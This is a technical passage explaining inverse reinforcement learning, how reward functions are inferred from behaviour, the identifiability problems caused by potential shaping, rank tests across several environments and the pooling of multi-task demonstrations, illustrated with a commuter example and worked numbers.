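# Multi-task and multi-agent reward learning: inferring several reward functions from behaviour

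## Inferring rewards from behaviour, for one agent and for several

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. The reward function represents what the agent is trying to achieve, as a rule that gives a number to each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Much of the theory of IRL concerns one agent with one reward function, but real records of behaviour often involve several agents or several reward functions: one person does many jobs, different people want different things, and agents react to one another.

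### A commuter's reward function

A woman travelling to work is at any moment in some *state*, which includes the station she has reached, the time and how full the platform is. Her *actions* are to board, to wait for the next train or to walk to the bus. Trains run late and carriages fill up, so an action leads to a given next state only with some probability. These probabilities are the *dynamics*. Her reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number to each action $a$ in each state $s$. It might subtract a little for every minute of travel, something for the fare, and rather more for standing in a crush. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The states, actions, dynamics and discount factor make up the *environment*.

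Her *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$. The standard assumption is that her policy has a high expected total of discounted rewards. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of the states she visited and the actions she took, and she is the *demonstrator*.

A program can imitate how a commuter travels without knowing her reward function. Counting how often she takes each action in each state gives an estimate of her policy, and with enough data the estimate is good. But it fails when her train line shuts, because it contains no useful information about stations she never used. With her reward function, a planner can put the new timetable into the environment and compute what someone with that reward would now do. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, in which a planner has to anticipate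 that commuters who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently will re-route differently. Using a recovered reward outside the environment that produced the data is called *transfer*.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this problem to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting, which argued that people decide differently when the rules around them change, so a model fitted to old decisions mispredicts new ones. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even a less drastic change than a closed line, such as a different amount of noise in the dynamics, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function still applies.

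Finding the true reward matters much less when the environment stays fixed. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never find that reward.

### Soft-optimal choice

A perfectly optimal agent reveals surprisingly little. It typically takes one action in each state, so an observer learns which action won and nothing about the margin. A reward function that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal and therefore "explains" any behaviour at all. Much current work assumes instead that the demonstrator is *soft-optimal*: she chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their long-run value. In the notation of Cao and colleagues,

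$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Q$ and $V$ solve the *soft Bellman equations*

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{a}\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting soft-optimally afterwards. It is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the dynamics $P$. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, and its log-sum-exp is a smoothed maximum of $Q$ over the available actions. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how random the agent's choices are. If the train is worth 2 and the bus 1, a commuter takes the train 73% of the time with $\lambda=1$, 88% with $\lambda=0.5$ and 62% with $\lambda=2$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the probability that she takes the better option approaches one. Doubling both the rewards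 and $\lambda$ leaves her behaviour unchanged, so many authors set $\lambda=1$.

An agent follows this rule if it maximises its reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that economists' "dynamic discrete choice" models lead to the same equations from different assumptions. In these models, the commuter always picks what is best for her at that moment, but her payoffs include random shocks that the analyst cannot see, such as a friend waiting on the platform. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the analyst cannot distinguish the two models from any record of states and actions. The randomness in the rule may therefore represent either the commuter's errors or reasons the analyst cannot see.

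The related *Boltzmann-rational* policy uses the ordinary optimal $Q$ in the same exponential formula. A Boltzmann-rational commuter chooses noisily now but values each option as though she will choose optimally from then on.

### Fitting a reward to demonstrations

*Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008 onwards, infers the reward from behaviour by assuming that the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal model. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the method from a constraint on features. Each state and action has a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, such as minutes spent standing, money paid and changes of train, and the reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of them, $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$. The policy's expected discounted feature totals must equal the averages in the demonstrations.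 A policy that meets this constraint earns as much reward as the demonstrator under her true weights, whatever they are, because the reward depends only on the features.

Many policies pass this test. The method takes the one with the greatest entropy, the most random policy that still matches the totals, on the ground that any more regular policy would build in a pattern the data do not support. The mathematics then delivers the reward almost as a by-product. Solving the constrained problem attaches a multiplier to each feature, the winning policy has the soft-optimal form above, and the multipliers sit where the reward weights $\theta$ should be. In practice the algorithm is a loop:

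1. Start with some weights $\theta$.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations for those weights and compute the feature totals that the resulting policy would produce.
3. Update $\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,(\text{observed totals}-\text{predicted totals})$, with a small step size $\alpha$, and return to step 2 until the totals agree.

Suppose the recorded commuters stand for six minutes per trip on average and the current weights predict nine. The update makes the weight on standing more negative, so the next policy avoids full carriages more. Gleave and Toyer show that, for linear rewards, the same step also raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Treating the method as maximising likelihood lets researchers replace the weighted sum with a neural network. The entropy argument doesn't cover neural network rewards, though the method still seems to work well with them.

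The modern version is called maximum *causal* entropy IRL. "Causal" means that the entropy of each action takes into account only what the agent could know when it acted. An earlier version maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, which mixes the agent's randomness with the environment's. When outcomes are uncertain, that version produces an agent that takes bad gambles, as if the commuter could decide that a tight connection will run on time. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the causal principle for very large populations in which each agent responds to the behaviour of the whole.

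*Bayesian IRL* uses a similar model of choice and gives a different kind of answer. It starts from a prior probability for every candidate reward function and multiplies each by the probability that an agent with that reward would have produced the demonstrations:

$$P(r\mid \text{demonstrations})\;\propto\;P(\text{demonstrations}\mid r)\,P(r).$$

Maximum-entropy IRL returns one reward function, while Bayesian IRL returns a distribution over reward functions. An analyst can use this distribution to see which parts of the reward the data determine and which still depend on the prior, but inferring it takes a lot of computation. In 2022 Gleave and Toyer judged that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments, while maximum-entropy methods had worked in simulated robot control. When there are several rewards to infer, the prior can also encode the belief that they are similar.

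### Potential shaping

Even unlimited demonstrations leave part of the reward undetermined. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, with zero for states where the trip ends, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. This is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Whatever a step adds on arrival in a state, the next step takes away on departure. Over a whole trip from $s_0$ the potentials cancel, apart from $-\Phi(s_0)$, and every route from the same starting point loses that same amount. Choices depend on differences between routes, so no choice changes.

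*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that even full knowledge of a soft-optimal policy leaves potential shaping undetermined. If the reward may also depend on the state reached, the policy does not determine how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes, because only the average affects the choice. For rewards that depend on state and action alone, Cao and colleagues count how many numbers remain undetermined. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ unknown numbers. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent constraints, and $n$ numbers stay free, one for each state. Behaviour therefore shows how much better one action is than another once their consequences are included, but not how much of the benefit arrives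 now and how much later.

This would be harmless if the environment never changed. When a reward depends only on states and actions, the shaping term is an average over next states under the old dynamics, so the terms may no longer cancel after a timetable change. Suppose the train from home runs to an interchange, the bus runs to a riverside stop, and the commuter can walk to her office from either. Without discounting, adding 5 to the reward for boarding the train and subtracting 5 from the reward for walking out of the interchange leaves the total for every trip unchanged, so the altered reward fits her behaviour perfectly. If engineers then divert the train to the riverside stop, the altered reward still includes the extra 5 for boarding, but she no longer makes the walk that cancelled it, so the model predicts that she will stick with the train. More data from the old timetable would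 not have exposed the mistake.

### Four settings

In the setting of *one reward in several environments*, an analyst might watch the same commuter before and after a closure changes the timetable. The analyst knows both timetables and assumes that the commuter's tastes have stayed the same. There is a single reward function to infer, and each environment places its own constraints on it. Cao and colleagues prove that observing a soft-optimal agent under two different discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, can determine its reward up to an added constant. A rank test can check whether the dynamics differ enough.

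A *task* here means one reward function to be inferred, whether it belongs to a separate job or a separate person. A transport authority with fare-card records faces *several labelled tasks*, because the card number identifies who made each trip and there is one unknown reward per card. The travellers share one environment, so having more of them does not by itself remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. Each person visits only a few stations, but Tran and colleagues combine the records so that one traveller's choices help fill the gaps in another's.

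If the authority has no card numbers, it faces *several tasks with unknown labels*. Arora and Doshi give the example of motorway drivers in the lane beside an entry ramp, who drive one way before the ramp joins, another way at the junction, and a third way after it. A recording of this traffic mixes behaviour from different reward functions. The analyst has to infer both the rewards and which stretch of driving goes with which reward, often without knowing how many rewards there are. Errors compound, because a wrong grouping distorts the inferred rewards, and the analyst then uses those rewards to assign the next trajectory to the wrong group.

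In a highway merge, several agents affect one another. The driver on the ramp speeds up or hangs back according to what she expects from the car already in the lane, and that driver does the same with her. Each driver's best action depends on what the other does, so "she acts optimally" has no clear meaning without an assumption about the other driver. Researchers model this as a *Markov game*, an environment in which several agents act at once and each has its own reward function. The analyst knows neither the drivers' reward functions nor how they respond to each other, and usually handles the second unknown by assuming some *equilibrium*.

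Real data can have features of more than one of these settings. Tran and colleagues model their tasks as independent, but a commuter who dislikes crowds is reacting to other commuters, and when a line closes, the crowds move too. Whether the independence assumption is good enough depends on how much of the reward concerns other people.

### Where the problem came from

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from an optimal controller's behaviour, and economists took up similar questions about utility in the 1970s. Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour for machine learning in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them.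 One of their criteria was to prefer the reward that gives the observed action the largest total margin over the next-best action. This criterion reflects the analyst's preference and adds no new evidence about the agent.

Extensions to several rewards came a decade later. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010) inferred the rewards of several agents from their uncoordinated behaviour and had a central controller maximise a weighted sum of those rewards. They report that the controller significantly outperformed the expert it had learned from when coordinating traffic signals in a simulated road network. Observing the agents cannot determine the weights, so someone has to choose how much each agent's reward counts.

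Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, treated the case of one agent doing many tasks and the case of many experts with different preferences as the same statistical problem. In their model, each demonstration has its own reward function, drawn from an unknown shared distribution. Each demonstration therefore gives some information about the shared distribution, and through it about the other reward functions. Their intended applications were behavioural experiments on people and animals, and machines that learn from several teachers.

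Alignment researchers want AI systems to act on what people want, and they took up IRL because those wants are hard to write by hand as a reward function. The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a $100,000 grant to Stefano Ermon of Stanford University and gives his argument for studying several agents. Ermon argued that specifying rewards is particularly hard with several agents, because the designer has to balance individual gain against the benefit to everyone, and that methods for learning rewards from people were well developed only for the single-agent case.

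The single-agent case is a poor model of the people whose wants we are trying to infer. People differ, so one reward function fitted to all of them may not describe any of them. Each person's commute, spending and work also reveal only part of what she wants, and none of them covers every situation that a machine acting for her might meet. Much of what she does is also a response to other people. A driver who brakes for a merging car may value courtesy, or she may expect the other driver not to yield.

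## Checking whether several environments determine one reward

A second environment removes the ambiguity in a demonstrator's reward only if it differs enough from the first. An analyst can check this before collecting demonstrations, because it depends only on the two environments' dynamics and discount factors.

### Any value function fits a single environment

Suppose a demonstrator is soft-optimal and her policy $\pi$ is fully known. Take any function $v$ that gives a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function produces the policy $\pi$ and has $v$ as its soft value function:

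$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s).$$

Adding the discounted future value to this reward gives $Q(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. The log-sum-exp of these $Q$ values over the actions is $v(s)$, because the choice probabilities sum to one. So $v$ satisfies the soft Bellman equations, which have only one solution, and the resulting policy is $\pi$. Behaviour in a single environment therefore does not determine $v$, which leaves one free number per state.

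A small example illustrates that freedom. It has two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9 and $\lambda=1$. The demonstrator picks each action half the time in both states. Setting $v$ to 0 in both states gives reward A below, which is $\log 0.5$ for every state and action. Setting $v$ to 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 gives reward B.

| | State 1, stay | State 1, switch | State 2, stay | State 2, switch |
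|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Reward B | −0.693 | −1.593 | −0.593 | 0.307 |

An agent with reward A has no preference about anything. An agent with reward B loses 0.9 in reward by moving from state 1 to state 2. State 2 is worth 1 more to her than state 1, or 0.9 after one step of discounting, so the loss and the gain cancel. In state 2, she gains an extra 0.9 in reward by leaving and loses the same amount in future value. Both agents therefore stay or move with equal probability.

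Suppose that each action has the opposite effect 20% of the time. The agent with reward A still chooses 50/50. For the agent with reward B, state 2 is still worth 1 more than state 1, but switching from state 1 only raises her chance of getting there from 20% to 80%. The benefit is $0.6\times0.9=0.54$ and switching still reduces her reward by 0.9, so it is worse than staying by 0.36. She switches $1/(1+e^{0.36})$ of the time, or 41%, in state 1, and by the same arithmetic 59% of the time in state 2. The two rewards, which were indistinguishable in the first environment, therefore produce different behaviour in the second.

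### The rank test

Ruling out reward B is not enough, because infinitely many other rewards also fit the first environment. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show how to check whether several environments together determine one reward using a matrix calculation, in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Let $v^1$ and $v^2$ be the demonstrator's unknown value functions in the two environments, and let $P^i_a$ be the matrix of next-state probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. Her reward is the same in both, so the formula above must give the same answer twice. Setting the two versions equal and rearranging gives, for every action $a$,

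$$(I-\gamma_1P^1_a)\,v^1-(I-\gamma_2P^2_a)\,v^2=\lambda\log\pi^2(a\mid\cdot)-\lambda\log\pi^1(a\mid\cdot).$$

The right-hand side comes from observed behaviour. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, this is a linear system of $|S||A|$ equations in $2|S|$ unknowns. One ambiguity never goes away: adding $c/(1-\gamma_1)$ to every entry of $v^1$ and $c/(1-\gamma_2)$ to every entry of $v^2$ changes nothing on the left, and it only adds $c$ to the reward everywhere. The rank of the system, meaning the number of independent constraints it contains, can therefore be at most $2|S|-1$. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

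$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_{|A|}}&I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

Dropping the minus sign on the second block does not affect the rank. If the rank is lower, some other change to $v^1$ and $v^2$ also satisfies all the equations, and the reward can change without changing the behaviour in either environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same failure in terms of potential shaping, where the reward is not determined if a non-trivial shaping term in one environment equals a non-trivial shaping term in the other.

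For the two-state example the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&0.28&-0.18\\0&0.1&-0.18&0.28\\1&-0.9&0.82&-0.72\\-0.9&1&-0.72&0.82\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two columns have the same sum as the last two, which reflects the constant that behaviour cannot determine. The columns have no other linear dependency, so the rank is 3, as the test requires. The two environments together determine the reward up to a constant. Observing the first environment twice would have given a rank of 2. Each further environment adds $|S|$ unknowns and $|S||A|$ equations, so the required rank for three environments is $3|S|-1$.

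Cao and colleagues had already given an equivalent condition, but in a form that is hard to verify, whereas the rank test needs one standard numerical routine. In 100 random trials with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 35 every time, which is the full $2\times18-1$. Random dynamics are an easy case, though, because the two environments share nothing, while real environments usually have a lot in common. Rolland and colleagues also tested a grid of 100 squares in which the agent's moves sometimes go astray, at a rate of 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. That difference was enough to recover the true reward up to a constant.

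### Different discount factors

The second environment can have the same dynamics as the first if the demonstrator discounts the future differently. The test then simplifies to subtracting each action's transition matrix from the first action's, stacking the differences, and checking that the result has rank $|S|-1$. In the example, the difference between the "stay" and "switch" matrices has rank 1, so the test succeeds. An agent with reward B and a discount factor of 0.25 would switch only 34% of the time in state 1, because the penalty for switching is immediate and she gives the later benefit much less weight.

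Cao and colleagues show the effect numerically in an environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They fitted a reward to one known policy with a discount factor of 0.95, from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy of an agent with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.25, all six runs came close to the true reward, up to a constant, and the errors were about ten times smaller.

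This route is difficult in practice because the analyst has to know both discount factors. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) treats the discount factor as known because inferring it from choices requires extra assumptions or other sources of information. The route also requires both people to have the same reward, but two people who differ in patience may well differ in their rewards too.

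A change in the dynamics is easier to find. Rolland and colleagues point out that the data can come from one person whose environment changes, as long as her reward stays fixed and she adapts to each change, as a commuter adapts to a new timetable. The analyst still has to assume that she is soft-optimal before and after the change, because a mistake she makes under only one timetable would look like information about her reward. If other commuters also adapt, the situation is a game, and identifying payoffs requires further conditions.

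### Near failures

An analyst rarely knows the dynamics exactly, and estimating them makes the rank unreliable. A tiny error can turn a matrix that fails the test into one that passes. The remedy is to look at the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The constant always accounts for one zero, so the second smallest singular value shows how much room there is to spare. If $\epsilon$ bounds the error in each estimated transition matrix, Rolland and colleagues prove that the true matrix passes whenever the second smallest singular value of the estimated one exceeds

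$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2).$$

In the two-state example, that singular value is 0.2 and the threshold is $1.8\epsilon$. The analyst can be confident in the result if she knows the rate at which actions fail in each environment to within about five percentage points. Estimation error falls with the square root of the number of observed transitions, so halving it takes roughly four times the data.

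Even when the dynamics are known perfectly, barely passing the rank test may be of little use. Suppose actions in the second environment fail only 1% of the time. The rank is still 3, so the reward is identifiable in principle. But in state 1, an agent with reward B switches 49.6% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent with reward A. An analyst would need about 49,000 choices made in that state to separate the two rates by two standard errors. With a failure rate of 20%, she would need about 130.

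Cao and colleagues suggest measuring this weakness by the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. When the ratio is large, small errors in the estimated policies and dynamics can become large errors in the reward. In the example, the ratio is about 12 when actions fail 20% of the time and about 200 when they fail 1% of the time. Anyone who reports that a reward passed the rank test should also report this ratio.

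*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a related result on which parts of a reward the data determine well. It covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features, for a demonstrator with a fixed time horizon. The paper proves that the squared error in the weights, scaled by the curvature of the loss in each direction, falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The loss measures how badly a reward explains the demonstrations. In directions where it curves sharply, a small change in the weights makes the fit noticeably worse, so fewer demonstrations are needed to determine them. The guarantee barely limits the error in flat directions, where different weights fit almost equally well. An analyst can compute the curvature at the fitted reward to see which combinations of features are still poorly determined.

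### Variables that the agent cannot influence

Some ambiguities remain however many environments the analyst observes. Suppose a commuter's state includes the weather, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. If we add 10 to her reward in every state where it rains, she receives the extra 10 on rainy days whatever she does, so her choices don't change. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the state contains a variable of this kind, the reward is not identifiable even up to a constant. This holds however many demonstrators the analyst observes, and even if the weather behaves differently in each environment.

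Most realistic models contain a variable the agent can't control, such as market prices, customer demand or the time of day. Rolland and colleagues give an example from corporate finance, in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. The model has 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, or 400 states. The two environments differ only in how volatile productivity is. Full identification requires a rank of $2\times400-1=799$, but the actual rank was 552.

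The uncontrollable variable, productivity, accounts for only 19 of the 247 missing dimensions. It adds a separate constant for each of its 20 levels, and the test already allows one constant. Most of the other dimensions are missing because the two environments are so alike, since investment changes the firm's capital in the same way in both.

### Assumptions that replace data

An analyst who cannot get enough environments can restrict the rewards under consideration, usually to weighted sums of $d$ known features. Rolland and colleagues extend the rank test to this case by adding the features as columns, which makes the target rank $2|S|+d-1$. If no combination of the features produces a constant reward, a rank of $2|S|+d$ identifies the reward exactly, with no free constant. In the investment model they used three features: the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation, and its investment.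 The rank was then 803, which equals $2\times400+3$, and the method recovered the reward.

The improvement from 247 missing dimensions to none came entirely from assuming that the reward depends only on the three features. If managers also care about something else, such as the size of their firm, the test still passes and the method returns a precise but wrong answer. The choice of features therefore needs evidence from outside the demonstrations.

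Another restriction is that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can then be enough, under a condition that Rolland and colleagues note is the same as the one for two different discount factors. In the two-state example, this restriction rules out reward B, because B treats staying and switching differently. The condition fails when the agent always moves from one group of states into another that can be entered only from the first. Adding $c$ to the reward throughout the first group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ throughout the second then does not change the agent's behaviour. An analyst can partly test the restriction by checking whether the observed policy is consistent with any state-only reward, since many policies are not.

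A known deadline also helps identify the reward. Before her last decision, a demonstrator weighs immediate against future reward, but at that decision the future adds either nothing or a known amount. If it adds nothing, an agent with reward B switches 29% of the time in state 1 and 71% in state 2. Cao and colleagues prove that, with a known deadline, a reward that stays the same over time is identifiable up to a constant, provided the agent can reach every state and her actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. Two decisions are enough in the two-state example. The analyst has to observe many separate runs up to the deadline, because the policy changes as the deadline approaches.

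Economists have long used a different method, fixing the reward of one action in each state in advance. Kang traces this method to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's work in 2002. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model. With these values fixed, a single environment is enough to determine the remaining rewards. Kang argues that this is a normalisation, not a restriction, because it rules out no preferences.

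That is true of behaviour in the observed environment, but not of predictions about a new one. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example has reward B, and the analyst fixes the reward for staying at zero in both states. The method then returns a reward of zero for switching as well, which is reward A plus a constant. It predicts 50/50 choices when actions become unreliable, but the demonstrator switches 41% of the time in one state and 59% in the other. The method is sound when the fixed values come from an invoice, as they might for an engine. If the analyst chose them for convenience, the analyst should not use the result to predict behaviour after the dynamics change.

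### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

Many analysts want the reward only so that they can predict behaviour somewhere else, and that takes less. Rolland and colleagues prove an exact condition for transfer from two observed environments to a third. Write $M_{12}$ for the matrix in the rank test, and $M_{123}$ for the larger matrix that includes the third environment. Every reward that fits the first two environments gives the right policy in the third if and only if

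$$\operatorname{rank}(M_{12})=\operatorname{rank}(M_{123})-|S|.$$

The third environment adds $|S|$ unknowns, the values of its states. The condition holds when it also adds exactly $|S|$ new constraints, which determine those unknowns but do not narrow the reward any further. Transfer is therefore safe when the analyst would learn nothing more about the demonstrator's reward by observing her in the third environment. When the condition fails, at least one reward fits all the observed behaviour but gives the wrong policy in the third environment.

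Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid with wind. At each step the wind pushes the agent one square in a random direction, and the probabilities of the directions differ between environments. The agent cannot influence the wind, so the reward is never identifiable. Each demonstrator up to the fourth narrowed the set of possible rewards, and further demonstrators did not. The reward recovered from four demonstrators was still visibly different from the true one, but it produced the right policy under wind probabilities that none of them had faced. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of demonstrators needed depends on how many values the wind can take. This makes sense because the probabilities of four directions can always be written as a combination of four sufficiently different sets of probabilities, so a new wind pattern adds no new kind of constraint.

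The investment model gave a similar result. The observed firms faced productivity shocks with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, and the condition held for a third environment with a volatility of 0.6. An economist could therefore predict investment in a far more volatile economy, even though the reward was 247 dimensions short of identification. This was possible because the third environment differed from the first two only in ways that they already differed from each other.

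Transfer to a new discount factor is harder to guarantee. Observing two discount factors in one environment guarantees transfer to any third if at least one action commutes with all the others. Two actions commute if their order does not affect where the agent is likely to end up. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two non-commuting actions in which transfer is not guaranteed. Moves on a grid commute except at the edges, yet transfer still worked on the grid, so the commuting condition is sufficient but not necessary.

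One environment is enough to answer some questions, such as how much two policies differ in value within it. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities as the reward gives the correct difference for any two policies in that environment. In the two-state example, this logarithm is reward A. Starting from state 1, always staying and always switching each earn a total of −6.93 under both reward A and reward B.

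The same reasoning applies when an option disappears from the environment and the remaining options lead where they did before. The shaping terms still cancel along every remaining route, so all the rewards that fit the old behaviour imply the same new behaviour. For example, a planner who has modelled a commuter's choices under one timetable can predict what she will do when her line closes, as long as the other services run as before and the planner has already observed her in the stations she will now use. If engineers instead divert the train to a different stop, the planner needs observations from a second environment or an additional assumption.

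### Choosing the environments

So far the analyst has taken whatever environments were available, but sometimes the analyst can choose them. A psychologist studying a mouse can build the maze, and a car maker can ask a driver to try different roads. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much an analyst gains from this control. They assume that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and that her reward depends only on the state.

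"Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" separates two sources of ambiguity. The first is *representational*: multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant never changes what an optimal agent does in any environment. The paper argues that this ambiguity doesn't matter. The remaining ambiguity is *experimental*, because the right experiments can remove it. Each observed policy gives a set of linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy, and each new environment adds more of them, so the region of possible rewards shrinks.

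If the analyst can choose any dynamics, she can find the reward as precisely as she likes, up to its scale and an additive constant, with a logarithmic number of experiments. If she has to choose from a fixed list, finding the best combination is hard, but she can do nearly as well by choosing, at each step, the environment she expects to add the most information. This works because an environment reveals less when she has already seen others that constrain the same part of the reward.

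Cao and colleagues need only two environments, while Amin and Singh need a sequence of them, because a soft-optimal agent's choice frequencies show how much better one action is than another as well as which is best.

### Choosing the tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, vary the reward as well as the environment. A person has concerns that apply to every task, such as her health, her finances and the law, and each task adds its own goal. They write her reward as $\theta_\star+R$, where $\theta_\star$ is the unknown personal part and $R$ is the known reward for the task. In their driving example, $R$ rewards a completed parallel park, and $\theta_\star$ covers the courtesy of not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

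The known part $R$ also fixes the scale of $\theta_\star$. Doubling $\theta_\star$ while $R$ stays the same changes how the person trades off $\theta_\star$ against $R$, so their behaviour will change in some task. Two versions of $\theta_\star$ lead to the same behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the person's personal reward $\theta_\star$ by binary search. It sets up an environment in which she can either stay in her current state or leave permanently for a reference state worth zero. She stays if $\theta_\star(s)+R(s)$, the sum of her personal reward and the task reward, is positive. Suppose her personal reward for some state is 0.3, and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With a task reward of 0 she stays, so the value is at least 0. With −0.5 she leaves, so it is at most 0.5. With −0.25 she stays,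 so it is at least 0.25. Each demonstration halves the interval for every state at once, because the learner can set a different task reward in each. Finding every value to within $\epsilon$ takes $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$ demonstrations, and seven are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. However, each demonstration shows what the person would do from every starting state, so in a large environment it may require a lot of observation.

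A machine that works for someone usually has to take the tasks as they come. Amin and colleagues allow them to arrive in any order, even the least helpful one, and use the following protocol:

1. A task arrives, and the learner knows its environment and its reward $R$.
2. The learner proposes a policy.
3. If the policy falls short of the person's own optimum by no more than $\epsilon$, she accepts it and the learner gets no further information.
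4. Otherwise she counts a mistake and demonstrates what she would have done.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every value of $\theta_\star$ not yet ruled out, and proposes the policy that would be best if $\theta_\star$ were at the centre. When the person rejects it, she demonstrates a policy that is better under the true reward. The learner's policy was at least as good as hers under the reward at the centre, so the true $\theta_\star$ must lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left.

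Each such cut shrinks the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$, where $d$ is the number of unknown values in $\theta_\star$. Every remaining candidate is good enough once the logarithm of the volume has fallen by about $d\log(d/\epsilon)$. Each cut lowers that logarithm by at least $1/(2(d+1))$, so there are at most $O(d^2\log(d/\epsilon))$ mistakes over any number of tasks. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $d$ is the number of features, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of states.

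This guarantee limits the learner's mistakes but does not ensure that it learns the reward. If the same task arrives every day, the learner copies the first demonstration, makes no further mistakes and never finds out what the person would want in other tasks. It may well get an unfamiliar task wrong when one comes. The bound limits how often this can happen, but not how much harm a single mistake does, which matters a good deal if $\theta_\star$ includes the person's safety.

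Amin and colleagues also give identification guarantees for a learner that can change only the task reward in a fixed environment. This is often more realistic than controlling the dynamics. A transport authority can't easily reroute a railway to study its passengers, but it can discount the slower train and see who takes it. Varying the discount is the same binary search, with the result in units of money. But the search is reliable only if the passenger always chooses what is best for her. If she takes the wrong train by accident even once, the search discards the half of the interval that contains the true value, and her later choices can't restore it.

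## Pooling demonstrations when the tasks are labelled

When every demonstration is labelled with its task, an analyst can fit a reward function to each task separately. This wastes data, because each traveller's fare card covers only a few stations and the other cards could provide information about the rest. Pooling means estimating the rewards together, so that data on one task help estimate the rewards for the others.

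Pooling demonstrations requires an assumption about how the tasks resemble one another. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the rewards are unrelated, no method does better than fitting each one separately. The weakest assumption is that most rewards lie near an average. Stronger assumptions let the analyst learn more from the same data but cause larger errors when they are wrong.

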